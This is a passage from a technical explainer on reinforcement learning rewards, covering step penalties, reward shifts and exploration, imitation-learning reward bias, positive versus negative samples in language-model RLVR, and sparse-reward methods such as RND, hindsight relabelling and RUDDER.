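A step penalty can be large enough to make failure the best option. Suppose the original corridor has no discount (γ = 1) and a pit to the left of cell 1. Stepping left from cell 1 now ends the attempt with a reward of −1, while entering cell 5 still gives a reward of 1. Every step, including the last, also has a penalty of c. From cell 1, walking four steps to the goal gives a return of 1 − 4c, and stepping into the pit gives −1 − c. The pit is therefore the better option when c is greater than 2/3.

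| Step cost | Return, goal | Return, pit | Best policy from cell 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | −1.1 | Walk to the goal |
| 0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | Walk to the goal |
| 2/3 | −1.67 | −1.67 | Either |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | Jump into the pit |

At a step cost of 0.5 both returns are negative, but the agent should still walk to the goal. Above a step cost of 2/3 it should jump into the pit, because the three extra steps to the goal reduce the return by more than the gap of 2 between the goal's reward and the pit's penalty. This threshold depends on where the agent starts. From cell 2, with a step cost of 1, the return is −2 for the goal and −3 for the pit, so the agent should head for the goal. Someone who watched an agent jump into the pit might suspect a bug or a failure of training even though the agent had found the optimal policy.

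A positive shift causes the opposite problem. In the original corridor with γ = 0.9 and no pit, suppose every step earns a bonus b. Finishing from cell 4 returns 1 + b, and wandering forever returns 10b, so the agent should never finish if b is above 1/9. Without discounting, any positive bonus is enough to prevent finishing, because the return from wandering grows without limit.

De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, give a correction that makes the shift harmless again. A finished attempt is equivalent to one in which the agent stays in a final state forever, collecting 0 on each step. Subtracting b only from the rewards during the attempt leaves those later zeros unchanged, which distorts the comparison. The correction subtracts b from each reward before the last and b / (1 − γ) from the last one, which covers the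 last step and all the imaginary steps after it. If b is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, the last reward falls by 1. Entering cell 5 then earns 0, wandering forever returns −1, and finishing from cell 4 is better by 1, as it was originally.

De Asis and colleagues wanted this correction because some algorithms subtract the average reward from every reward, so that they don't have to learn a large offset common to all the value estimates. They found that this subtraction can speed up learning in tasks that end, provided the last step gets the correction. With γ = 1 the correction would be infinite, so it can't fix the problem with the step penalty in the pit example.

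### Step costs, penalties and limits

Designers mostly use step penalties to make an agent finish sooner. Without a penalty, a direct walk and a detour are equally good in the undiscounted corridor. Any step penalty, however small, makes the direct walk better.

The penalty for an event determines how much other reward an agent should give up to avoid it. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, describes a simulated mouse that McCallum put in a maze in 1993. The mouse received 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for each collision with a wall, and −0.1 for every other move. Ignoring discounting, the penalty for a collision equals that for ten ordinary moves, so the mouse should hit a wall if doing so saves eleven moves. In the corridor with a penalty of 1 per step, the pit's penalty has to exceed 2 before the agent prefers the goal.

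A penalty can also be the only nonzero reward in a task. In a pole-balancing system from 1990 that Tomasik cites, the agent received 0 until the pole fell and then −1. With γ = 0.9, a fall on the tenth step contributes −0.39 to the return and a fall on the fiftieth about −0.006, so discounting gives the agent a reason to put off the fall. Without discounting, a fall contributes −1 whenever it happens, so the agent gains nothing by delaying one that it can't prevent. Other designers give +1 for every step on which the pole stays up. This scheme has no negative rewards, but like the discounted penalty, it favours keeping the pole up for as long as possible.

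Some designers want to set a limit, such as at most one collision per hundred drives, instead of a fixed penalty. They can record collisions as a separate *constraint cost*. A common method subtracts λ times this cost from the reward and adjusts λ during training, raising it while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when the policy is well within it. The same collision might therefore carry a penalty of 0.5 at one point in training and 5 at another. The final value of λ reflects how hard it was to do the task within the limit, so it is a poor guide to how bad anyone thinks a collision is.

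All of these affect what the agent tries while it is still unskilled. Suppose a car receives a reward of 1 for arriving, −1 for crashing and 0 for staying parked, and an untrained policy crashes on nine drives out of ten. Driving then averages −0.8, so the car may learn to stay parked before it learns to drive, even though a policy that crashed on fewer than half its drives would average more than 0. Penalising time spent parked discourages this, but if the penalty is too large, an early crash becomes attractive, as the pit did. With a constraint cost, a high starting value of λ can also keep the car parked, while a low one allows many crashes early on, which is tolerable in a simulator but not on a road.

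### Why −1 per step can help an agent explore

Many algorithms learn an *action value* for each move in each state, which is the return to expect after making that move, and then mostly choose the move with the highest value. The values usually start at or near 0, which can be a high or a low estimate depending on the rewards.

In the corridor without the pit or the discount, an agent that always picks the move with the higher value, and steps left when there is a tie, never leaves cell 1 under the original rewards. It steps left into the wall and receives 0, which matches its estimate, so it repeats the move. Suppose instead that every step earns only −1. If each update moves a value halfway towards its new estimate, the first step left lowers that move's value to −0.5, and the agent's second step is to the right. Moves it has made keep ending up with lower values than moves it hasn't, and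 it enters cell 5 on its twelfth step without ever acting at random. This is *optimistic initialisation*. The true values of the cells run from −4 to −1, so a starting value of 0 is too high, and the agent keeps moving on as experience lowers its estimates.

In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car in a valley has too weak an engine to drive straight up the hill to its goal, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. It receives −1 on every step until it reaches the goal, and nothing in those rewards indicates where the goal is. If the agent's action values start at 0, each −1 lowers the values of the actions it has tried, so it tends towards positions and speeds it hasn't tried yet. This can eventually take it over the top. A policy-gradient algorithm without learned values lacks this push to explore. If attempts end after 200 steps, every failure returns −200,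 so when all attempts fail, subtracting the average return leaves zero and the algorithm has nothing to learn from.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) showed in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* that adding b to every reward is equivalent to leaving the rewards unchanged and lowering every starting value by b / (1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a shift of −0.5 is equivalent to starting every estimate 50 higher. In their tests on Mountain Car and four grid-navigation tasks, this shift improved exploration by DQN, a standard algorithm that learns action values with a neural network.

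Surprisingly, the researchers found that DQN explored worse when they added a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The bonus is never negative and is high everywhere at the start of training, so it acts as a positive shift and makes untried actions look worse than tried ones. The bonus improved exploration once they subtracted a constant large enough to keep it below zero. Positive shifts were useful when the agent learned from a fixed set of recorded data. The agent can't test untried actions there, so giving them low value estimates guards against choosing one because of an overestimate.

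The formula b / (1 − γ) assumes that rewards go on forever, but in Mountain Car success ends the attempt. The −0.5 therefore also gives the agent a stronger reason to finish. Since finishing is the task, the experiment doesn't separate this incentive from the optimism. *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (2014) presents a method that addresses this problem. It divides rewards by the size of the first one the agent finds, then adds γ − 1 to each, which totals −1 if the rewards never end. Starting value estimates at 0 is then as optimistic as expecting one more reward of that size. Because the shift would push agents to end attempts early, the method also gives them a final penalty for the steps they avoided. Negative shifts remain in use, and *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) discusses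 them as a way to improve exploration when an agent learns to set a genetic algorithm's parameters.

### Survival and termination bias

Designers choose the signs of a reward function when they write it by hand, but in adversarial imitation learning the signs come from a formula that they may have picked for other reasons. A network called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's steps from the agent's, and outputs D, the probability that a step came from the expert. The agent earns more for steps that look like the expert's. One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is always positive, and another, log D, is always negative. After an attempt ends, the agent usually earns 0.

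*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the choice of reward formula can matter more than the demonstrations. In its smallest example, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal. Another policy goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. Even with a discriminator that separates the two policies as well as possible, the positive formula gives about 0.3 for the step from 1 to 2 and 0.477 for the step to the goal. The step back earns about 0, since the expert never makes it. With γ = 0.99, an agent can therefore score higher by taking the detour, which collects the 0.3 twice and returns 1.06, than by copying the expert, which returns 0.77.

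They then tried the positive formula on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose attempts end when it falls. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for everything, so the reward was the same positive number on every step and held no information about the expert. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score, and did better than an agent trained to copy the demonstrations directly. When every step gives a positive reward, the agent collects more by staying upright longer. A good score on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that an imitation algorithm has learned anything from the expert.

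The same formula failed completely on tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible, even with 600 demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by having the discriminator learn a reward for the state after an episode ends, instead of assuming it is 0.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two problems *survival bias* and *termination bias*, and argues that rewards that can be positive or negative can overcome both. Kostrikov and colleagues are less optimistic about such rewards because the discriminator easily identifies the unskilled agent early in training. Most rewards are then negative, and the agent often learns to end the attempt before it learns to imitate. Both claims can be true if the bias fades for agents that get through this early stage.

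*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests, includes two tasks that make it easy to detect a bias towards ending early. In both, the agent can move between two states until time runs out or enter a third state that ends the attempt. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm with this bias does well on the −1 task and badly on the +1 task, so anyone who ran only the −1 task would think the algorithm worked.

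### Negative reward and suffering

Because negative reward resembles punishment, some writers have asked whether it amounts to suffering. Tomasik argues that present-day agents deserve a very small amount of moral consideration, and he suggests replacing punishments with rewards. He also raises an objection. If an agent has a fixed lifetime, adding a large constant to every reward makes them all positive without changing its behaviour, and it seems absurd that this could turn suffering into happiness. He considers placing the zero point where an agent would rather end its life than continue, but doubts that so much should depend on whether its lifetime can vary. He finds it more plausible, with reservations, to distinguish what an agent avoids from what it seeks. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, set consciousness aside and define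 happiness as the TD error. In an endless task, adding a constant to every reward leaves this unchanged once the agent's values have adapted. By their definition, an agent that knows its world perfectly has an average happiness of zero, however good or bad its rewards are. The definition matched the happiness that people reported during a gambling game no better than reward alone did (average correlations of 0.56 and 0.59 respectively). The arbitrary zero point shows that a minus sign in the code isn't by itself evidence of suffering. It doesn't show that no agent suffers, and the argument covers only shifts that don't change behaviour. If an agent can stop at any moment for a return of 0, a negative expected return from continuing makes stopping the better choice, but this is a fact about the agent's incentives and doesn't settle whether it feels anything.

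## What do language models learn from penalties for wrong answers?

Some RLVR graders score a wrong answer as 0 and others as −1, but the choice makes no difference under GRPO. In the earlier example with two correct responses out of eight, rewards of 1 and 0 led to advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. Rewards of 1 and −1 lead to the same advantages, because subtracting the mean removes any shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes any change of scale. Either way, GRPO penalises a wrong answer as long as another response in the group is correct.

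The rewards and penalties within a group also balance. Here 2 × 1.73 and 6 × 0.58 both come to about 3.46. If seven of the eight responses are correct, each correct one gets +0.38 and the single wrong one gets −2.65. Because an ordinary training run applies both in equal total amounts, you can't tell from its results how much the model learned from each. Researchers have tried to find out by training on only the correct responses or only the wrong ones.

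### How a penalty changes the other options

A language model computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The policy gradient changes the logarithm of the sampled token's probability, log pₛ = zₛ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Its derivative is 1 − pₛ with respect to the sampled token's logit and −pₖ with respect to any other token k's logit. A reward moves the logits in this direction and a penalty moves them the opposite way, so a penalty of size 1 lowers the sampled token's logit by 1 − pₛ and raises every other token's logit by that token's own probability.

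Suppose the next token is X with probability 0.6, Y with probability 0.3 or Z with probability 0.1. One unit step against X lowers its logit by 0.4 and raises Y's by 0.3 and Z's by 0.1. The new probabilities are in the ratio 0.6e^(−0.4) to 0.3e^(0.3) to 0.1e^(0.1), or about 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12. Real training steps are much smaller, but a large one makes the pattern easier to see:

| Update | X | Y | Z |
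| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Reward X | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Penalise X | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Penalise Y | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Reward Z | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

A penalty for producing token X carries no information about which other token is right. If token Y was already more likely than token Z, most of the probability that X loses goes to Y, even when Z is the right token. In that case, penalising X helps only a little. Rewarding Z would help much more, but the model has to sample Z before training can reward it.

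Penalties have little effect on tokens the model is almost certain to produce. If a token has probability 0.99, a unit penalty lowers its logit by only 0.01. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) argue that this protects basic knowledge such as grammar, since most words in a wrong answer are still used normally.

Penalising Y lowers the probability of Z as well, even though Z's logit goes up, because X's logit goes up much more. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, worked out when this happens. For a small step of size η with weight w, the probability of a token i that the model did not sample changes by about

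Δpᵢ = η w pᵢ (Σⱼ pⱼ² − pₛ − pᵢ)

In the example, the sum of the squared probabilities is 0.46. When training penalises Y, the bracket for Z is 0.46 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.06, and because w is negative, Z loses probability. A penalty can also make the model's output more or less varied, depending on how likely the penalised token was. Researchers measure variety by *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads probability evenly over many tokens and low when it concentrates probability on a few. Penalising a token whose probability is below this sum of 0.46, such as Y, lowers the entropy, while penalising one above it, such as X, usually raises it. Rewards have the opposite effects.

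### Training on right or wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues split RLVR into *positive sample reinforcement*, which updates the model only on correct responses, and *negative sample reinforcement*, which updates it only on wrong ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset, with eight responses per problem. Each correct response had a weight of +1 and each wrong one had a weight of −1. They then drew 256 answers to each test problem and computed pass@k. The table includes results for AIME 2025, a set of 30 harder competition problems:

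| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Positive only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Negative only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, positives weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Negative-only training, which penalized wrong answers but never rewarded correct ones, came within a point of GRPO at pass@1 on MATH and did not reduce the untrained model's pass@256. Positive-only training also raised pass@1, but it was already behind the untrained model at pass@4. Entropy dropped quickly during positive-only training and stayed close to its original level during negative-only training.

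The last row is the researchers' own method, Weighted-REINFORCE, which uses both correct and incorrect responses but multiplies the weight of the correct ones by 0.1. It did at least as well as GRPO in every column. The AIME figures are weak evidence, because at pass@256 the gap between 56.7% and 50.0% is two problems. Comparing the positive-only and negative-only runs with GRPO and PPO is also imperfect, because the GRPO and PPO runs included a small penalty for drifting from the original model and the other two didn't.

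The difference between positive-only and negative-only training is puzzling, because on average their updates should be the same. The chances of a right and a wrong answer add up to 1, so raising the first lowers the second by the same amount. In the three-token example, if only X is correct, rewarding X changes the logits of X, Y and Z by 0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. The model samples X 60% of the time, so the average change is 0.24, −0.18 and −0.06. Penalising Y on 30% of samples and Z on 10% gives the same average. This is because weights of 1 and 0 for right and wrong answers differ from weights of 0 and −1 only by a constant, which acts as a baseline and doesn't change the average update.

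The gap must come from how training differs from this average. Training uses a few sampled answers, takes finite steps and reuses each batch for several updates. Zhu and colleagues also average over the tokens in each response, so length affects the weights.

Sampling can reduce variety. Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, each with probability 0.3, and one wrong answer with probability 0.4. If the model samples the first acceptable answer, a unit reward raises that answer's probability to 0.55 and cuts the other acceptable answer's to 0.20. The model is then more likely to sample the first answer again and be rewarded for it. If the model samples the wrong answer instead, a unit penalty raises the probability of each acceptable answer to 0.39. This effect is consistent with the drop in entropy under positive-only training, but the example doesn't prove that it caused the drop.

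Zhu and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without writing out long reasoning first. They trained it with the long reasoning turned off. Negative-only training brought its MATH pass@1 to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scores with long reasoning on, and GRPO did about as well. Positive-only training didn't improve the model.

They also report that negative-only training gets worse if it continues for hundreds of updates, while Weighted-REINFORCE does not. They mainly studied Qwen models, which already reason well. Since a penalty shifts probability to outputs that were already likely, a weaker model might gain much less.

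### Positive samples sharpen, negative samples explore

Results on other models were less encouraging. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the split on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, where *sample polarity* means whether a response is correct or wrong. They compared training on each polarity alone with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses both. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, either polarity alone improved the training reward, but less than both together. Training on wrong responses alone roughly matched DAPO at pass@32 instead of beating it.

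Training with only rewards or only penalties worsened the performance of a Qwen model that had already been trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. The third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, began to guess answers without working them out when it was trained with only rewards. With only penalties, it made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled characters. Tang and colleagues explain that repeated penalties keep moving probability away from likely tokens, and some of it ends up on irrelevant ones.

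They also measured how each polarity changes the text. *Sharpening* is the share of short word sequences in a new response that had already appeared in earlier correct responses. *Discovery* is the share that had never appeared. Positive-only training scored highest on sharpening and negative-only training scored highest on discovery, with DAPO between them on both. Responses became shorter with positive-only training and longer with negative-only training.

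This supports the claim that penalties promote exploration, in the sense that the model writes things it hasn't written before. It's weaker evidence that the model finds new ways to solve problems, because any new sequence counts as discovery, and even the garbled output from Qwen3-8B-Base would have counted.

Tang and colleagues then varied the weights of correct and wrong responses when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Heavier rewards made the training reward rise faster but reduced variety, and heavier penalties did the reverse. The results depended mostly on the ratio of the two weights, and giving correct responses half the weight of wrong ones produced the best validation results.

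The 0.5 here and the 0.1 in Weighted-REINFORCE scale different quantities, so they can't be compared directly. Advantages measured against the group's mean sum to zero, so halving the positive ones gives penalties twice the total weight of rewards. Zhu and colleagues start from raw rewards of 1 and −1 and multiply only the positive ones by 0.1. With two correct responses out of eight, rewards then have a total weight of 0.2 and penalties a total weight of 6, which is 30 times as much. Both studies favour giving more weight to penalties, but by different amounts.

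In Tang and colleagues' own comparison, Weighted-REINFORCE beat DAPO by about one point on average over five benchmarks, for each of the three models. Another method beat DAPO by 3 to 5 points. It gave extra weight, mostly early in training, to likely tokens in wrong answers and unlikely tokens in right ones, the two cases in which the softmax calculation predicts that an update will usually increase variety.

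YSS and colleagues tested that prediction by training SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on one kind of token at a time. Here "likely" means above the sum of the squared probabilities:

| Update | Entropy | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward likely tokens | Fell | Stable, but soon stopped improving |
| Reward unlikely tokens | Rose | Collapsed into random text |
| Penalise likely tokens | Rose | Collapsed into random text |
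| Penalise unlikely tokens | Fell | Improved early, then collapsed into confident or repetitive text |

Models trained on all the wrong responses learned quickly but later collapsed, much as Zhu and colleagues had seen over long runs. Models trained on all the correct responses performed about as well as those trained with DAPO. Two of the three collapses in the table came with rising entropy, so more variety was not always better.

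### Near misses and shared wording

GRPO gives every wrong answer in a group the same penalty, whether it contains one slip in an otherwise sound argument or no argument at all. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, argue that a model learns more from plausible mistakes, because it quickly learns to avoid obvious ones. They trained a separate model to write convincing wrong solutions, rewarding it for wrong final answers with well-formatted, coherent reasoning. In one of their examples, a network trained to judge solutions scored the convincing wrong answer at +3.34, the correct answer at +3.21 and an ordinary wrong answer at −3.13.

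They used these solutions in *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. Each pair contained a correct response and a plausible wrong one. After this training, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had already been through reinforcement learning improved by a further 2.03% on average. The researchers also tried pairing correct responses with ordinary wrong ones, but only training with plausible mistakes improved on reinforcement learning for all three models they tested.

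The correct responses came from the same model in both cases, so the choice of mistakes probably made the difference. The comparison doesn't show that the same would happen in RLVR, where the model makes its own mistakes and penalties aren't paired with particular right answers.

Penalizing near misses can also discourage correct steps, because near misses share most of their text with right answers. Suppose a sound first step appears in one of the two correct responses in a group of eight and in five of the six wrong ones. Under GRPO, that step gets a total weight of 1.73 − 5 × 0.58, or about −1.2, so the update discourages it. If all eight responses share the step, the weights sum to zero. Negative-only training has no positive weights to offset the penalties, so within any one batch it can only discourage the step, although the probability of a nearly certain step will hardly change.

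*Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* (2025) describes a finding by Deng and colleagues that penalising wrong answers very similar to right ones can make the right ones less likely. YSS and colleagues describe a related result from preference training, which Ren and Sutherland called the *squeezing effect*. Penalties there also lowered the probability of many other responses and left the model concentrated on a few. The "penalise Y" row in the token table is a small example of this, with X gaining probability and both Y and Z losing it.

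This may be one reason plausible mistakes worked well in DPO. The method compares two whole responses, so if both begin with the same words, those words cancel out.

### When only the penalties are reliable

All this assumes that the grader is right. A program that runs a few tests on a piece of code can prove that the code is wrong, but code that passes may still have bugs that the tests missed. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured how often this happens. When Qwen3-4B wrote programs for two sets of coding problems, 21% of the solutions that passed the public tests were wrong on CodeContests and 65% were wrong on TACO. GRPO would have rewarded all of them. (A grader can also reject right answers, in which case the penalties are the mistakes.)

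Their method penalises solutions that fail and never rewards those that pass. It has two safeguards against the collapse that other researchers found. The penalty on a solution fades once that solution is much less likely than it was under the original model. The method also multiplies each penalty by the share of solutions in its group that passed, so a group in which every solution failed has no effect.

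The method reached an average pass@16 of 52.9% on Qwen3-4B across five benchmarks in code, logic and mathematics, compared with 48.9% for GRPO and 50.7% for Weighted-REINFORCE. On Qwen3-8B the figures were 52.1%, 48.3% and 48.8%. The gain may come partly from not rewarding bad solutions and partly from the variety that penalties preserve, both of which can raise pass@16. The result supports using penalties as a safer signal when tests are incomplete, but it doesn't show that they're better when the grader is accurate.

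### Can a model do without penalties?

Rewarding some answers already lowers the probability of others, since probabilities must add up to 1. For this reason, Xu and Fang proposed training on correct responses alone in *Improving Reasoning Ability via Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation under Positive Rollouts* (May 2026). They call the effect an *implicit negative gradient* and prove that, leaving aside a term that encourages variety, each wrong answer's logit falls at a rate equal to its probability. The "reward X" row shows the same effect on Y and Z. But a correct answer that the model didn't sample also loses probability this way, as the second acceptable answer did earlier.

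Positive-Only Policy Optimization (POPO) had a slightly higher average pass@8 than GRPO for all six models tested. The most striking result was on AIME 2025, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 36.67% with POPO (11 problems) and 30.00% with GRPO (9 problems).

POPO also adds other components, including a slowly updated copy of the model that stabilises training. Without the slow updating, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on AIME 2025 and a set of olympiad problems fell from 37.3% to 30.9%. That is below GRPO's 33.3%, so dropping penalties alone can't explain POPO's advantage. Xu and Fang also ran a version that included wrong responses but reinforced them instead of penalising them, so it doesn't test what penalties would have added.

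YSS and colleagues' method, WAPO, keeps GRPO's general approach but discards every update with a negative advantage. They tested it on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. On two sets of questions that required several searches, WAPO had the best pass@1 and pass@k for every model. On mathematics, it performed about as well as the alternatives. When they trained Qwen3-4B on one set of mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2025, GRPO had the better pass@1, but WAPO had the better pass@32 (76.7% against 70.0%, a difference of two problems).

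This conflicts with the idea that positive-only training must destroy variety. The weights may explain the difference. In Zhu and colleagues' version, a correct answer has a weight of 1 even if the model already gets the question right every time. WAPO subtracts the group's mean first, so the weight is 0.75 when two of eight responses are correct and 0.125 when seven are. When all eight are correct, the weight is 0 and the responses no longer change the model. WAPO still uses the wrong answers, because their number determines the weight of the correct ones.

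### Do penalties teach, or do they preserve variety?

Penalties could help by teaching the model which answers to avoid, or by stopping it from settling too soon on one way of answering. Zhu and colleagues' MATH results show signs of both. Negative-only training raised pass@1 from 63.2% to 75.7%. Preserving variety can't explain that rise, because the untrained model already had all its variety. The penalties must have moved probability towards right answers, whether or not the model gained any new ability. At pass@256, negative-only training matched the untrained model's 96.9%, while GRPO fell to 95.5%, a gap that preserving variety alone could explain.

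To separate the effect of variety from the effect of information about wrong answers, an experiment could reward correct answers as usual but assign penalties at random, keeping their number and size the same. Random penalties on a model's own answers cancel on average, so they carry no information about which answers are wrong, but they can still disturb a model that is settling on one answer. If pass@k at large k held up as well as it does with real penalties, that benefit would come from variety. Any extra gain from real penalties would come from information about which answers were wrong.

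Another test is to preserve variety without penalties and see whether the advantage of penalties disappears. An entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability out, could do this, but Zhu and colleagues show that it works differently from a penalty. If tokens X, Y and Z have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a unit step on the bonus raises Z's logit by 0.14 and Y's by 0.09, so the least likely token gains most. Penalising X instead raises Y's logit by 0.3 and Z's by 0.1. A model trained with the bonus might therefore do worse because it gives more probability to nonsense, rather than because it lacks the information in the penalties. WAPO's weights would make a fairer comparison, since they limit how far the model concentrates its probability without favouring unlikely tokens.

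If penalties only preserve variety, penalising plausible mistakes should be as useful as penalising obvious ones when the total penalty and resulting entropy are the same. Di and colleagues found that penalising plausible mistakes was more useful, which suggests that penalties also teach the model. However, they didn't match the entropy, and every training pair also favoured a correct answer, so the test still needs repeating with penalties alone.

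## What happens when rewards are rare?

Under GRPO, a language model learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. On a hard task, this may be true of most groups. Robots and game-playing agents that almost never reach their goal face the same problem.

### Sparse, delayed and uninformative rewards

A *sparse* reward is zero on almost every step or attempt. A *delayed* reward comes long after the actions that earned it, though it may come on every attempt. In the Atari game Bowling, for example, the agent sees its points only at the end of an episode (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018, *RUDDER*). An *uninformative* reward is the same whatever the agent does, like the −1 per step in Mountain Car before the car first reaches its goal.

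A sparse reward isn't always hard to find. In the five-cell corridor, an agent that flips a coin at every step reaches cell 5 after 20 steps on average, and in a corridor of 100 cells it would need 9,900. But suppose a lock opens only if an agent makes 20 binary choices correctly. A random agent succeeds about once in a million attempts (2²⁰), and every extra choice doubles the expected number of attempts. If the lock instead stopped the agent at its first wrong choice, the agent could find the combination within 21 attempts, because each failure would identify one correct choice.

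*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the equivalent calculation for GRPO. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, a group of G answers contains no correct one with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. If p is 1% and G is 8, about 92% of groups (0.99⁸) have no correct answer and produce no update from the reward. Groups of 64 would lower the figure to 53%, but each group would require eight times as many samples.

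At a 1% success rate, the model can still learn. About 8% of groups of eight answers contain a correct one. Nearly all of these groups contain exactly one correct answer, which gets the largest advantage possible in a group of that size. If the success rate is one in a million, training may end before the first success.

*RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) measured the effect of rare rewards on Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, using short programming problems. With four answers per group, 83% of answers received no reward, and in 74% of groups every advantage was zero. If every problem had been equally hard, only about 48% of groups would have had all-zero advantages. The failures must have been concentrated on certain problems, from which the model learned little or nothing.

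The model may still change when the reward has no effect. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that the penalty for drifting from the reference model still applies in these groups, and that these updates can make the model worse on hard prompts. A change in the model's parameters is therefore not evidence that it is learning from reward.

### Which step earned the reward?

Even when a reward arrives, the learning algorithm has to determine which steps led to it, a problem called *credit assignment*. An attempt at the lock with 19 correct choices gets the same reward of 0 as an attempt with none. *HDPO* (2026) describes the same difficulty in language models.

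Temporal-difference learning passes credit back slowly. In the corridor, if each update corrects half of the error, cell 1 keeps its starting value of 0 for the first three direct walks. The fourth raises it to 0.046, compared with a true value of 0.729. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that the number of updates needed to correct such errors can grow exponentially with the delay.

An algorithm can avoid this by crediting every action with the full return that followed it. That return includes the effects of later luck and mistakes, so the algorithm has to average over many attempts to estimate what one early action contributed.

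### Ways to change the signal

*Shaping* adds rewards for progress toward the goal. Potential-based shaping keeps the best policy the same, but the designer still has to know what counts as progress. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2020) gives the example of rewarding a household robot for getting closer to a coffee machine, which could lead it into a dead end.

A *novelty bonus* adds reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, so the agent has something to learn from before its first success. One well-known version is *random network distillation* (RND), which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*:

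1. Create a neural network with random parameters and never train it. Its output for a given screen is arbitrary but fixed.
2. Train a second network to predict the first one's output on the screens that the agent sees.
3. Use the squared prediction error as the bonus i, and train the agent on e + i, where e is the game's own reward.

The error is high on unfamiliar screens and falls as the agent sees more screens like them, so the bonus shrinks. An older approach gives the agent a bonus for failing to predict what happens next. An agent trained that way can get stuck in front of a source of randomness, such as a television showing static, because its predictions never improve. RND avoids this problem because the correct output for each screen never changes.

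*Hindsight relabelling* changes the goal after the attempt. In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues tested it on a row of n bits, where each action flips one bit and the agent has to match a target pattern. Every step earns −1 until the patterns match. If the agent ends at the wrong pattern, the algorithm stores the attempt a second time with that pattern as the target, so the second copy counts as a success. The policy takes the target as an input, so it can use what it learns about one target to reach another. DQN alone solved the task only up to 13 bits, but DQN with relabelling solved it up to 50.

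Relabelling requires a task with many possible goals and a learning algorithm that can learn from attempts at a different goal. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) adds that relabelling may not help if the real goals are too far from anything the agent reaches by chance. In tests with a robot arm, Andrychowicz and colleagues found that relabelling worked better with a plain success-or-failure reward than with a shaped one.

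*Return redistribution* moves reward to earlier steps without changing an attempt's total. In RUDDER, a network processes the attempt step by step and predicts its final return, and each step's reward is the change in that prediction. Suppose the network predicts 20 points at the start of a game, raises this to 70 when the agent picks up a key, and the agent finishes with 80. The first step gets 20, picking up the key gets 50, the last step gets 10 and all other steps get 0. Because the total is unchanged, the best policies stay the same when there is no discounting.

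Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on a grid where the agent loses a little reward on each step towards a bomb, but defusing the bomb brings a large reward at the end half the time. RUDDER learned to defuse it faster than all the alternatives at every delay they tried. The benefit was less consistent across 52 Atari games, where adding RUDDER to PPO gave higher final scores on 29 and lower ones on 23. Prediction errors can also create spurious rewards. RUDDER only moves reward around, so it can't help an agent whose attempts have all earned 0.

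*Process rewards* score the steps of an answer as well as its result. *VeriGate* describes an approach that combines a learned model's step scores into one reward, which replaces the verifier's. This gives different wrong answers different scores, but training then depends on which steps the learned model scores highly.

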